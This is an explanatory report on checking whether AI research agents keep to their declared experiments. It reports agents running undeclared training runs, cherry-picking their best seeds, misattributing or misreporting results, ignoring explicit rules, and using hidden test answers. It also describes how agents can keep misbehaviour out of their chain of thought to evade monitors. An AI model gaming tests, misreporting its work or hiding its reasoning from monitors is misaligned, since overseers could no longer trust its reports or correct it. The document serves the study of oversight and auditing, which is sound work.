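Crashes can't explain most of this excess, although failed launches are probably common. OpenAI reported in October that agents succeeded on their own in 35% of its tasks that involved launching training runs, compared with 79% of those that involved monitoring them. But the metered average is about 14 GPU-hours a run, above the declared limit of 12.8. If the extra runs had mostly crashed early, the average would have fallen below the limit.

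Agents can also have good statistical reasons for extra runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents at a standard set of software problems. An agent's score on a single pass through the problems varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which pass they picked. They recommend doing several runs and calculating how many are needed to detect the expected effect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that telling apart the coding agents it tested on one model would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

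The AI company Prime Intellect had agents try to speed up the training of a language model and gave them a slightly high estimate of the noise between runs. In 62 of about 100 attempts, the agent measured the noise itself, and these attempts tended to rank near the top. Punishing every undeclared repeat would discourage this good habit, so a laboratory could instead allow a few runs for measuring noise in each declaration.

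Grouping the curriculum agent's jobs by their settings narrows the explanations down:

| Group | Runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, as declared | 24 | 300 |
| Stage 2, as declared | 16 | 200 |
| Crashed within minutes, then restarted | 8 | 8 |
| Winning order again, with new seeds | 48 | 832 |

The crashes are not suspicious and used almost no computing time. The other 48 runs all used the winning order rather than random order. Each took about 130 minutes, against a declared limit of 96. According to the storage log, each run read about 460 million tokens instead of 300 million, so the extra time was not just due to a slow disk. The agent gave the winning order over 50% more training than it should have for a fair comparison.

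The agent may have been pursuing a reasonable follow-up question, such as whether the advantage lasts with more data, but it should have filed a new declaration for that. If it reports the declared comparison of eight runs against eight and describes the longer runs separately, the main result is still valid, though the laboratory must deal with the overspent budget. If it compares long runs of the winning order with short runs of random order, the comparison can't show whether the order of the examples matters.

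### Why the number of runs matters

The extra runs would be a problem even if they had used the declared amount of data. The agent would then have 56 runs of the winning order to choose from, including the original eight. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best eight of 56 will average about 3 points above the true mean. Reporting only those eight would produce the full gain the agent forecast, and exceed the 2-point threshold for success, even if the order of the examples made no difference.

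*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) presents InnovationEval, which tests whether an agent can discover a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent human-written paper it has never seen. The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. In a summary with the same title, Owen and Bye (2026) report that the agents' best efforts achieved only 15% of that technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time.

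*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) summarises Owen's finding that agents ran many near-identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents disclosed this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they were aware of it. Once Owen removed the selection that the task didn't allow, little of the claimed improvement remained.

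Choosing the best result separately for each dataset is especially misleading. Suppose an agent trains the same model eight times and tests it on five datasets, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 2 points on each. The best of eight scores is on average about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, so picking the best score on each dataset raises the average by about 2.8 points. Picking the one run with the best overall average would raise it by only about 1.3 points, because the noise partly averages out across datasets. Also, probably none of the eight trained models achieves all the reported scores.

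A reviewer can detect selective reporting from the platform record if it links every score to a run. For example, the record can show that an agent trained the same configuration eight times but reported scores from only five of those runs. The rules in *The Agentic Scientist* also prohibit agents from dropping failed seeds from the results, and they require the final evaluation to train the chosen method afresh, so a score that came from a lucky run is unlikely to be repeated.

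Software can't link scores to runs just by searching the agent's files for matching numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numerical claims in 18 papers that agents had written. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. A check that only looked for each number somewhere in the files accepted 87–95% of these misattributed numbers.

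The checker built by Alfaqeeh and colleagues also tests whether the text around a number identifies the right result. Human labellers agreed with it on 78 of the 85 claims it certified. It certified only about a quarter of all claims, but most of the rest could be traced by hand, so a laboratory should have a person check uncertified numbers rather than treat them as false. The researchers suggest that agents insert values directly from result files instead of retyping them. A laboratory could also require a run identifier beside every number in a report.

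Agents misread their results as well. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) compared agents' verdicts with logged results in 310 experiments on speeding up language-model training and 150 on chip design. Of the results that agents called improvements, only 16% in the training task and 29% in chip design beat the best result so far. Later experiments built on 91% of these supposed improvements in the training task and 52% in chip design. If the declaration names the comparison, software can work out the verdict from the log before the agent takes its next step.

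### What metering can't show

The same computing time can serve very different purposes. Eight GPUs running for 96 minutes use 12.8 GPU-hours whether they train a model, generate text with a finished one or guess passwords. The hashes of the code, weights and data rule out most of these possibilities, but they don't show why an agent trained a model. An agent that trains a model on code to compare two orderings of the training examples does exactly the same computing as one that wants a better coding model for its next project.

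Hardware measurements can help identify what kind of work a job is doing. Different neural networks produce different patterns of processor activity and memory use over time, and a classifier can learn these patterns. Weiss and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques for Downstream Machine Learning*, classified jobs on a computing cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with more than 95% accuracy. Earlier attempts on the same data were about 5% less accurate.

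Even a classifier with 95% accuracy would mislabel about 500 jobs in a day with 10,000. The jobs studied also came from a cluster whose users had no reason to disguise their work. An agent could add pointless calculations to make one kind of job resemble another, and a new kind of model might not match any pattern the classifier has learned. Most importantly, the classifier identifies the type of network, not the purpose of the experiment. A laboratory can read its own agents' code, so it would gain less from such a classifier than an outside inspector would. It could still use one as a cross-check, for instance to find a job declared as an evaluation that behaves like training.

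### Proving how a model was trained

Other researchers have looked for ways to prove that a particular training process produced a particular model. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed an influential method in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The trainer saves the model's weights at intervals, along with the settings and the order of the data. A verifier picks some of the intervals, repeats the training from the weights saved at the start of each, and checks that the result is close to the weights saved at the end.

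The verifier can't demand an exact match, because the same training program can give slightly different results each time it runs on GPUs. In 42 of Prime Intellect's attempts, the agents discovered this by repeating a recipe with the same seed. These differences are much smaller than those between seeds, but any tolerance could let some forged results pass.

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed extending the idea to agreements that limit large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and developers would keep enough records to prove how they had produced those weights. Inspectors would check a sample of chips, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build up a hidden supply.

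The original method turned out to be insecure. In *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang and colleagues (2023) forged proofs using a fraction of the computation that earlier attacks needed. They concluded that nobody could build a provably secure version without a better theory of how neural networks learn.

Later work closed some of the gaps:

- Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, had the trainer commit to a random seed in advance. They also used the fact that a model temporarily does better on data it has just seen, which helps a verifier check whether the declared data was really used at that point. Their tests caught all the attacks on proof of learning known at the time. A few added examples would probably be much harder to detect than a replaced dataset.
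- Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, reproduced training exactly on three types of GPU by controlling how numbers are rounded. This removes the need for a tolerance. Their largest model had 117 million parameters, about a sixtieth of the size of the curriculum model.
- Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, used cryptography, which gives much stronger guarantees and keeps the data secret. But proving a single training step took about 15 minutes for a model with 10 million parameters.

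A laboratory that controls its own computers could use a simpler check: repeat one of the 40 declared curriculum runs, chosen at random, which would take at most 12.8 GPU-hours, or 2.5% of the budget. If the new score differs from the original by much more than scores normally vary between runs with the same seed, someone should investigate.

None of these methods shows how many other runs took place. An agent could give a perfect proof for its best run and omit the 55 others, so a laboratory still needs the scheduler's count.

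### Evidence that outsiders can inspect

Outsiders can rarely check a declaration against platform records. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* found that 83% of the 24 runnable systems it examined had released their code. Only 38% had released seeds or execution traces, so at most 38% had released traces. With the code alone, an outsider can try to repeat a result but can't count the attempts that preceded it.

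These figures cover publicly described systems, and developers may keep traces they don't publish. Keeping such traces is feasible. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) tested agents in 72 combinations of agent, task and reference material, and the researchers kept a full copy of the code, a runnable script, the submitted predictions and the execution logs for every method they evaluated.

### Checking an action before it takes effect

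Some deviations arise because an agent's action had an effect the agent didn't intend. Suppose the curriculum agent means to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file, but an earlier edit has moved everything down by one line. The agent overwrites the wrong lines and gets no error message. It may then honestly report that it changed only the order of the examples.

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) studies software that checks actions before they take effect. In tests on 640 edits to Python files, edits located by line number corrupted 99.1% of files after a shift of one line. Edits that quoted the exact text to be replaced never landed in the wrong place, because they failed visibly if the text didn't match. Althoubi's safer editing tool makes no change when the location is ambiguous. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but rejected many valid edits.

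The software checks that a command's syntax is valid, that the program exists and that the program accepts the chosen options. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands in a test set of 9,930 and wrongly flagged 10% of valid ones. All the false alarms came from the options check, because some programs' help text is incomplete. The other two checks alone caught half of the invalid commands. A typical check takes less than three milliseconds, so a laboratory could check every command an agent issues.

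The invalid commands were artificial. Althoubi also tried 42 commands from a real model, but all were valid, so we don't know what share of agents' actual mistakes the software would catch.

Althoubi also says that the software checks only whether an action is valid and unambiguous as written, not whether it is wise or what the agent is using it for. A correctly typed command to start the curriculum agent's 41st run would therefore pass. The software also assumes that the agent makes mistakes but isn't trying to cheat.

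## Checking whether the agent followed its stated plan and purpose

An agent may not have followed its stated plan or purpose even when its metered runs, code and data match the declaration. Agents often depart from their plans. Auditors can find many of these departures by comparing the plan with the code, logs and final report, and in research prototypes language models now do much of this comparison. Purpose is harder to check, and people have to infer it from what the agent did.

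### How often agents keep to a plan

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three language models write a plan for each task and then carry it out. The tasks were household chores in a text-based simulation, two collections of website tasks, and bug fixes in real software. After writing its plan, the agent worked in the usual way, taking one action and reading the result before choosing the next. It could still see the plan, but no software made the agent follow it.

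A program then discarded any text in each plan that didn't describe an action and tried to match the remaining steps to the log of actions. The agent passed only if it had carried out all of those steps in the declared order, though it could take other actions in between. One plan was to take a mug from a countertop, clean it at the sink and put it in the coffee machine. The agent looked at a second countertop before it found the mug, which the program allowed.

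The table gives the share of attempts in which the agent kept to its plan. Each range covers the three models.

| Benchmark | All plans | Plans of 4–5 steps | Plans of 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 22–27% | 37–50% | 0–1% |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 28–45% | 25–39% | 9–13% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixes) | 12–25% | 13–26% | 6–21% |
| WebArena (websites) | 42–68% | 59–69% | 18–52% |

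The paper's abstract gives 22–45% for the first three benchmarks, which omits the lowest figure in its own table, 12% for one model on bug fixes. (For WebArena, the text of the paper gives 66–69%, which also disagrees with the table.)

Agents followed long plans much less often than short ones. This may be partly because every attempt ended after 24 actions, so an agent with a long plan could run out of actions before finishing it.

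Two people also judged 100 of the household attempts, and they agreed on 71. That sounds better than it is, because two people who gave the same mix of answers at random would have agreed on about 55. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Corrected for chance, agreement here was (0.71 − 0.554) / (1 − 0.554), or 0.35, where perfect agreement would be 1. The program's agreement with each person was about as weak (0.31 and 0.34). The percentages in the table therefore depend heavily on what counts as keeping to a plan. People who disagree this often about household chores would probably disagree at least as often about research, where the steps are vaguer.

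An agent can fail the check without being at fault. For example, an agent that planned to wash a mug in the sink but skipped that step because the mug was already clean would fail, although it had acted sensibly.

None of the three models was among the strongest available, and none of the tasks was research. *From Plan to Action* (2026), a large study of programming agents, also found that agents follow a given plan to varying degrees. Without a plan, they use their own strategy, which only partly overlaps with the standard plan.

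### When software enforces the plan

Oota and colleagues also built software that makes the agent follow its plan. The model first picks one of four ways of planning: a fixed list of steps, a list it revises as it goes, a tree of subgoals, or several rival plans that it tries out before choosing the best result. Each way of planning has its own software, which then controls the order of the work.

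With the best of four ways of planning on each benchmark, enforcement raised the success rate of the model DeepSeek-V4 from 48% to 92% on household chores and from 36% to 44% on bug fixes. The researchers could identify the best way only after trying all four. When the model chose which way to use, it succeeded on 72% of the chores and 42% of the bug fixes. On WebArena, it then did no better with enforcement (46%) than without it (47%).

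The 92% success rate comes from trying rival plans, which gives the agent about three attempts at each task. But the extra attempts don't explain the whole gain. When an agent without an enforced plan made three attempts and the same kind of judge picked one, it succeeded on 53% of the chores.

An agent can follow a plan in order and still not finish it. When DeepSeek-V4 planned bug fixes as trees of subgoals, the plans averaged nearly 14 steps, of which the agent completed two. Planning this way still fixed more bugs than the other ways of planning, so completing the plan is not the same as solving the problem.

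The quality of the written plan also predicted success poorly. Another model graded the household plans from 0 to 3 without seeing what happened next, and the correlation between grade and success never exceeded 0.18. A reviewer who reads a well-written plan in a declaration may likewise learn little about whether the experiment will work.

A launch gate could enforce some parts of a research plan. In the curriculum experiment, it could block stage 2 until all 24 stage 1 runs had finished, then require eight runs of random order as well as eight of the winner. Plans often have to change for good reasons, so a laboratory should probably enforce only the steps that keep the comparison fair.

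### Two research projects

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether agents follow instructions in real AI research. Kirgis and colleagues asked the researchers behind two unpublished conference papers to write down their main research questions. They then gave each question to an agent, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use. The researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, reviewed the agents' papers. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

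The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers. The team spent more than a hundred hours analysing the logs, and its summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, reports that the agents ignored explicit rules about how much time to spend exploring, how often to get a review from AI tools, and how long the paper could be.

Both agents spent less than half of their budget for model use and finished with hours to spare, although they could see their usage and had instructions to use up the budget. Both abandoned their most ambitious targets within the first day, after testing them on poor-quality or synthetic data, and neither changed course much after that. The AI reviews they did request raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

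Two projects are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI, and they recruited some collaborators who don't share it. The findings about ignored rules and unspent money depend on logs rather than the reviewers' taste, so they are more reliable than the judgments of quality.

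Checking only the platform record would miss some departures from the plan. An agent that uses 45% of its budget is below its maximum, so the shortfall is visible only against a separate estimate of expected use. A large shortfall is a reason to ask what the agent dropped. If it dropped its main target on the first day of a six-day run, the declaration doesn't describe the work it did on the remaining five days.

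### Comparing the plan, the code, the logs and the report

Reading logs for a hundred hours isn't practical for every experiment, so several groups have built software to do it. Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *RIDAR*, describe an auditor that reads the whole transcript of a research agent's work and keeps a ledger. A language model goes through the transcript in segments and enters three kinds of fact: the goals of the task, the constraints (such as limits on data, network access or time) and the results, including those of failed runs. It compares every experiment, plan, claim and citation with the ledger. For a plan, it has to answer five questions:

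- After a bad result, did the agent change the plan in a way that favours the outcome, instead of fixing a demonstrated error?
- Did the abandoned version produce results that the report leaves out?
- Did the agent record the change truthfully, or rewrite the plan as if it had been that way from the start?
- Does the design set an easier problem than the stated goal, or a comparison that the agent's method can't lose?
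- Did the agent silently drop a planned experiment, or report it as done?

A model from a different company then checks each suspected violation against the transcript and looks for any the first model missed. Conventional software makes sure that the first model reads every segment, and it also checks numbers and references to the transcript.

To test the auditor, 17 AI researchers marked the violations in 60 transcripts averaging about 800 steps. RIDAR found 83% of the violations the researchers marked, and 87% of its findings matched one of theirs, so about one finding in eight was a false alarm. Another language model decided which findings matched. A weaker model in the checking role raised fewer false alarms but found only about 54% of the violations.

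Siow and colleagues then ran the auditor on 300 new transcripts, from six combinations of model and agent software. It reported 3,964 violations across 299 of them. Even if one in eight of these violations is also false, about 3,500 remain. Because nearly every experiment would have a violation, a laboratory would have to rank the violations by how serious they are to decide which experiments people should read about.

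Most of the auditor's findings concerned the agents' reports. Agents misdescribed what they had done or exaggerated what it showed in 58% of cases. Some findings concerned agents breaking limits that the researchers had deliberately left unenforced. In a set of machine-learning contests, for example, the agents could open the folder of hidden answers, though they had been told not to use them to develop their methods. The auditor found that in 88% of these attempts, an agent had let test data shape its method or had exploited the way the scoring program worked.

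Siow and colleagues also built a simpler version that gives the agent feedback while it works. In 60 matched pairs of attempts, the average number of violations left at the end fell from 14.9 to 9.4. In eight of the pairs the number rose, mainly because the live version missed violations and seldom because agents ignored its feedback. A laboratory may therefore get more from telling an agent about a deviation immediately than from recording it for later.

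#### Checking the report against the code

An agent's report can describe one method while its code does something else. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents ReAgent, an auditor built to detect such mismatches. ReAgent first extracts each claim from the report, along with its datasets, settings, measures and results, and looks for the matching code. It can find a module that the agent described but never wrote, one that exists but never runs, or a result that the agent typed into the program instead of computing. It then runs the relevant experiments and compares the output with the report. It may make small repairs, such as correcting a file path, but not change the method.

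The check requires both reading the code and running it. Code that reproduces the reported number may use a different method from the one in the report, which only reading it would reveal. Even if the code matches the description, the reported number may have come from somewhere else, and finding that out requires running the code.

Missing material limits this kind of audit. Shen and colleagues started with 188 collections of code and reports written by agents, but could audit only 96. For 79 of the others, they lacked a dataset or a trained model. They classed the excluded collections as unverifiable, not inconsistent. A laboratory that audits its own agents would probably have such files, and it could take the claims it checks from the declaration as well as from the report.

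#### Checking the report against the logs

In the study of misattributed numbers, most unsupported figures came from the agent's own files but from the wrong run, measure or experiment. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also looked at why agents failed a benchmark's integrity checks, which only 21 of 135 submissions passed. Most failures were mismatches between the paper and the work. The criteria meant to detect outright cheating, such as typed-in results or leaked test data, almost never found any.

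This seems to conflict with RIDAR's findings on the machine-learning contests, but the tasks and criteria differ, and the choice of judge also affects pass rates. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the submissions with a different model and its software, twice as many passed as under the official judge. A laboratory that changes its auditor shouldn't compare its agents' pass rates from before and after the change.

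Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave a language model the same evidence as their rule-based checker. The model traced more of the genuine numbers but also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. They recommend using both checkers.

#### Auditors that people can question

People can also use an auditor to investigate an experiment while it is still running. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves a checkpoint of the whole project, including its code and data, after every action. A separate audit agent can read all the checkpoints. A scientist can ask it why the research agent did a particular analysis, have it reproduce a result, or return the project to an earlier state.

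Queen and colleagues inserted errors into claims from the system's own research and asked an audit agent to find them. It scored 96.5% on F1, a measure that is high only when an auditor finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms. People also reviewed the research, and those with an audit agent reported findings that matched the inserted errors at nine times the rate of those with only the paper and the code. That comparison somewhat favours the audit agent, because the second group also lacked the checkpoints. Inserted errors may also be easier to find than those an agent makes on its own.

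The audit agents found at least one genuine problem. In one project, the research agent had gained access to the test data while developing a model. The researchers identified the round where this happened, went back to an earlier checkpoint, closed the gap in the sandbox and repeated the affected work. Without the checkpoints, they might have had to discard the whole project.

#### Checking each action against the plan

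All of these auditors review what an agent has already done. *PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) instead compares each action with a plan before the action takes effect. It defends agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. A separate planner sees only the user's request and lists the actions that the request should need.

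The system allows an action that exactly matches one on the list and blocks any action that uses a tool not on the list. If the tool is on the list but the details differ, a language model decides whether the difference is harmless, as with "lastweek" instead of "last_week".

Gong and Deng tested this on 1,054 attacks against an agent instructed to obey any command it came across. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 72.8% to zero. With exact matching alone, the system wrongly blocked 27% of harmless actions in one group of tests and 38% in the other. Adding the model's judgement reduced these rates to 1% and 3%.

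A laboratory could use the same order of checks, starting with exact comparison and using a model's judgement only for near misses. It could also have a separate model write the reference plan from the researcher's original request. But Gong and Deng's method relies on a short, predictable list of actions, which is realistic for "summarise this email" but not for six days of research. The model that judges near misses also reads the agent's stated reason for the action, a weakness that Anthropic avoids by hiding agents' explanations from its classifier.

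### Justified adaptation, careless drift and misreporting

Auditors will find far more deviations than a laboratory could treat as offences. Many will be innocent, like those of human researchers who changed their plans because a reviewer asked them to. The response should depend on the kind of deviation.

A justified adaptation has a reason that would hold whatever the results were, and the agent discloses it. In an invented example, the curriculum agent discovers before any scores exist that it can't produce one of its 12 easy-to-hard orders, because the dataset lacks the difficulty ratings that order needs. It files an amendment and tests the other 11, so stage 1 has 22 runs instead of 24. The laboratory has nothing to correct, but it should make sure that filing the amendment didn't disadvantage the agent.

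Careless drift happens when an agent stops following the plan for no good reason but doesn't hide the change. The overlong papers and ignored review schedules that Kirgis and colleagues found are probably examples. A paper's length is easy to see, and the agents had nothing obvious to gain from breaking the rule. Repeating the instruction may not help, so the laboratory should have software enforce it where possible. The laboratory should also check whether the main result still stands.

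Misreporting means that the report contradicts the record. Siow and colleagues describe an agent that combined several models to identify plant diseases from photographs. To test whether its choice of models was stable, the agent repeated the selection on 40 random resamples of the data. One model appeared in 38 of the resamples, another in 25 and a third in 22. The agent later added a fourth model without repeating the analysis to include it. But its report stated that the core of the final combination had appeared in more than 90% of the resamples, which was true of only one of the four models.

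An agent that carelessly departs from its plan can end up misreporting what it did, as may have happened here. Adding the fourth model may well have been sensible, and failing to repeat the analysis may have been an oversight. The serious fault is the sentence in the report, because a reader would have relied on it. The laboratory should correct the report and check the agent's other work for similar claims.

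Siow and colleagues draw two further distinctions that a laboratory could adopt. If no run produced the reported result, they call it fabrication, which is worse than misdescribing a real result. If the agent sees results and then changes its design to favour the outcome, disclosing the change is honest but doesn't make the new design preregistered.

Auditors often disagree about how to label a violation. RIDAR's F1 score fell from 85% to 73% when it had to match the human researchers' violation types. One reason is that a single event can involve several violations, while each finding has only one label. A laboratory can avoid some of these disputes by asking simpler questions. It can use the platform record to determine whether the agent made the change before it could see the results, and an audit to determine whether the report describes what ran.

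Risk review still requires approval before any change that could raise the risk category, such as a switch to a much larger model, even if the agent has a good reason and fully discloses the change.

### Inferring the purpose

An experiment can follow its plan exactly and still serve a purpose the agent didn't declare, such as producing a better coding model in the curriculum experiment. The declared purpose might also be true but incomplete, if the agent wanted both the comparison and the model.

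What people can observe are choices that would be more likely under one purpose than another:

- **Missing comparisons.** The declared question can't be answered without random order. If the agent never ran it, or gave it poor settings, it was probably after something else.
- **Unnecessary work.** A test of whether the trained models can exploit security flaws contributes nothing to a question about the order of examples.
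- **What happens to the results.** An agent that only wants to compare scores has no need for the trained models once it has the scores.
- **When the agent stops.** After 40 runs, the agent has its answer. If it keeps training the winner, it may have another use for it.
- **What the researcher asked for.** The original request is the best evidence of what the experiment was supposed to do, because the agent didn't write it.

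Any one of these clues is usually weak. Suppose 1 in 100 agents that file a declaration like this one secretly wants a better coding model (all figures in this example are illustrative). Such an agent would keep its best trained model 80% of the time. An honest agent would keep it 10% of the time, perhaps because its software saves everything by default. If the agent does keep the model, the probability that it had the undeclared purpose is

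(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 0.07

or about 7%. That is seven times as high as before, but the agent is still very probably honest.

Now suppose the agent loads the saved model in a different project. Among agents that kept the model, half of those with the undeclared purpose would do this, but only 1 in 100 of the honest ones. The probability that this agent has the undeclared purpose rises to about 80%. A person should now investigate, although there could be an innocent explanation, such as a researcher having asked for the model to be reused.

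Nobody knows the real figures, so a laboratory would have to estimate them from experiments it had already investigated. The calculation mainly shows why an auditor should look for evidence that honest agents rarely produce. That evidence may arrive late, because an agent may not use a trained model until weeks after the experiment ends.

A better form would make part of the purpose checkable by having the agent declare what it will do with everything the experiment produces, for instance "delete all 40 trained models within a day of recording the scores". Software can compare this declaration with the storage log. If the agent later needs one of the models, it can file an amendment, so a reviewer learns about the new use before it happens.

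### Does reading the agent's reasoning solve the problem?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. An obvious response to the difficulty of checking an agent's purpose is to read this reasoning. If the agent wanted a better coding model, it may have written that down.

An agent's reasoning sometimes contains evidence found nowhere else. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that code and logs can show that an agent did something invalid without showing whether it knew it was exploiting a weakness in the test. The agent's reasoning may show whether it knew, and a small, cheap model can scan all of the reasoning and pass suspicious parts to people.

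Siow and colleagues found a case in which an agent's working record contradicted its conclusion. The agent had developed a faster way for a language model to generate text. While writing its report, it realised that it had never measured a figure it gave for a rival method, so it removed the figure and stated that no comparable one was available. It still concluded that its own method was "the most cache-efficient among parallel decoders", a claim that the missing figure left unsupported.

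Evidence from 2026 is mixed on how far people can rely on such reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examined models' reasoning on school mathematics, where each step can be checked. The models often reached correct answers through invalid reasoning, and more often on harder problems. They had no monitor to evade and no reason to hide anything, so written reasoning can be a poor account of how a model got its answer even when the model is not misbehaving.

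*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that people confuse several properties. Reasoning may be visible without reflecting what the model computed internally, and a monitor may or may not be able to detect the behaviour it is looking for. The paper reports two case studies on three openly available models:

| Subject | Inside the model | Monitor |
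|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities | Measurements found signs that the model represented the relevant information and used it | Did no better than always giving the commonest answer, even with the correct answers to hand |
| Factual questions with a hint from an authority | Seven analyses failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the behaviour | Correctly distinguished changed answers from unchanged ones |

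Success at one therefore doesn't guarantee success at the other. The failure on security vulnerabilities is especially concerning for risk review, because reviewers most want to know about experiments of that kind. But two case studies on three models can't show how common such failures are.

Other work is more encouraging. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites a 2026 evaluation that found most frontier models fairly, though not perfectly, easy to monitor. It also cites earlier evidence that models struggle to evade a monitor on tasks they can't do without writing out their reasoning. A research project that takes days is probably such a task, at least in part, so an agent would find it hard to pursue an elaborate hidden aim without writing any of it down. A simple aim, such as keeping a copy of a good model, needs much less reasoning, so an agent could more easily leave it out of its written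 reasoning.

Models can also learn to omit their misbehaviour from their reasoning. According to the same paper, they did so after researchers trained them only on documents that described a monitor. Research agents will probably come across descriptions of a laboratory's monitoring, because they work on its code and read its documents.

Outside auditors face a further difficulty because they may get only a summary of a model's reasoning, which could omit information they need. A laboratory can read everything its own models write. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives users of its reasoning models only summaries, as a deliberate safety decision, while Anthropic offers a setting that returns the full text.

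Incriminating reasoning should count for much more than innocent reasoning. Suppose again that 1 in 100 agents has an undeclared purpose, that 40% of those agents write something that reveals it, and that 2% of honest agents write something that looks equally suspicious (these figures are also illustrative). A suspicious passage then raises the probability of an undeclared purpose from 1% to about 17%, which justifies a closer look. Innocent-looking reasoning lowers the probability only to about 0.6%. A laboratory can therefore use reasoning to select experiments for review, but it should not skip a review it would otherwise have done because the reasoning looks innocent.

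The laboratory also has to avoid training its agents on what the monitor finds. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an experiment in which researchers put agents under strong training pressure to satisfy a monitor of their reasoning. The agents kept exploiting the test, but their reasoning now looked harmless. Keeping the reasoning informative means giving up whatever improvement this training would have brought, a loss known as the monitorability tax. Similarly, if a laboratory rewarded agents for reasoning that agreed with their declared purpose, they would probably learn to write such reasoning whatever the experiment was for.
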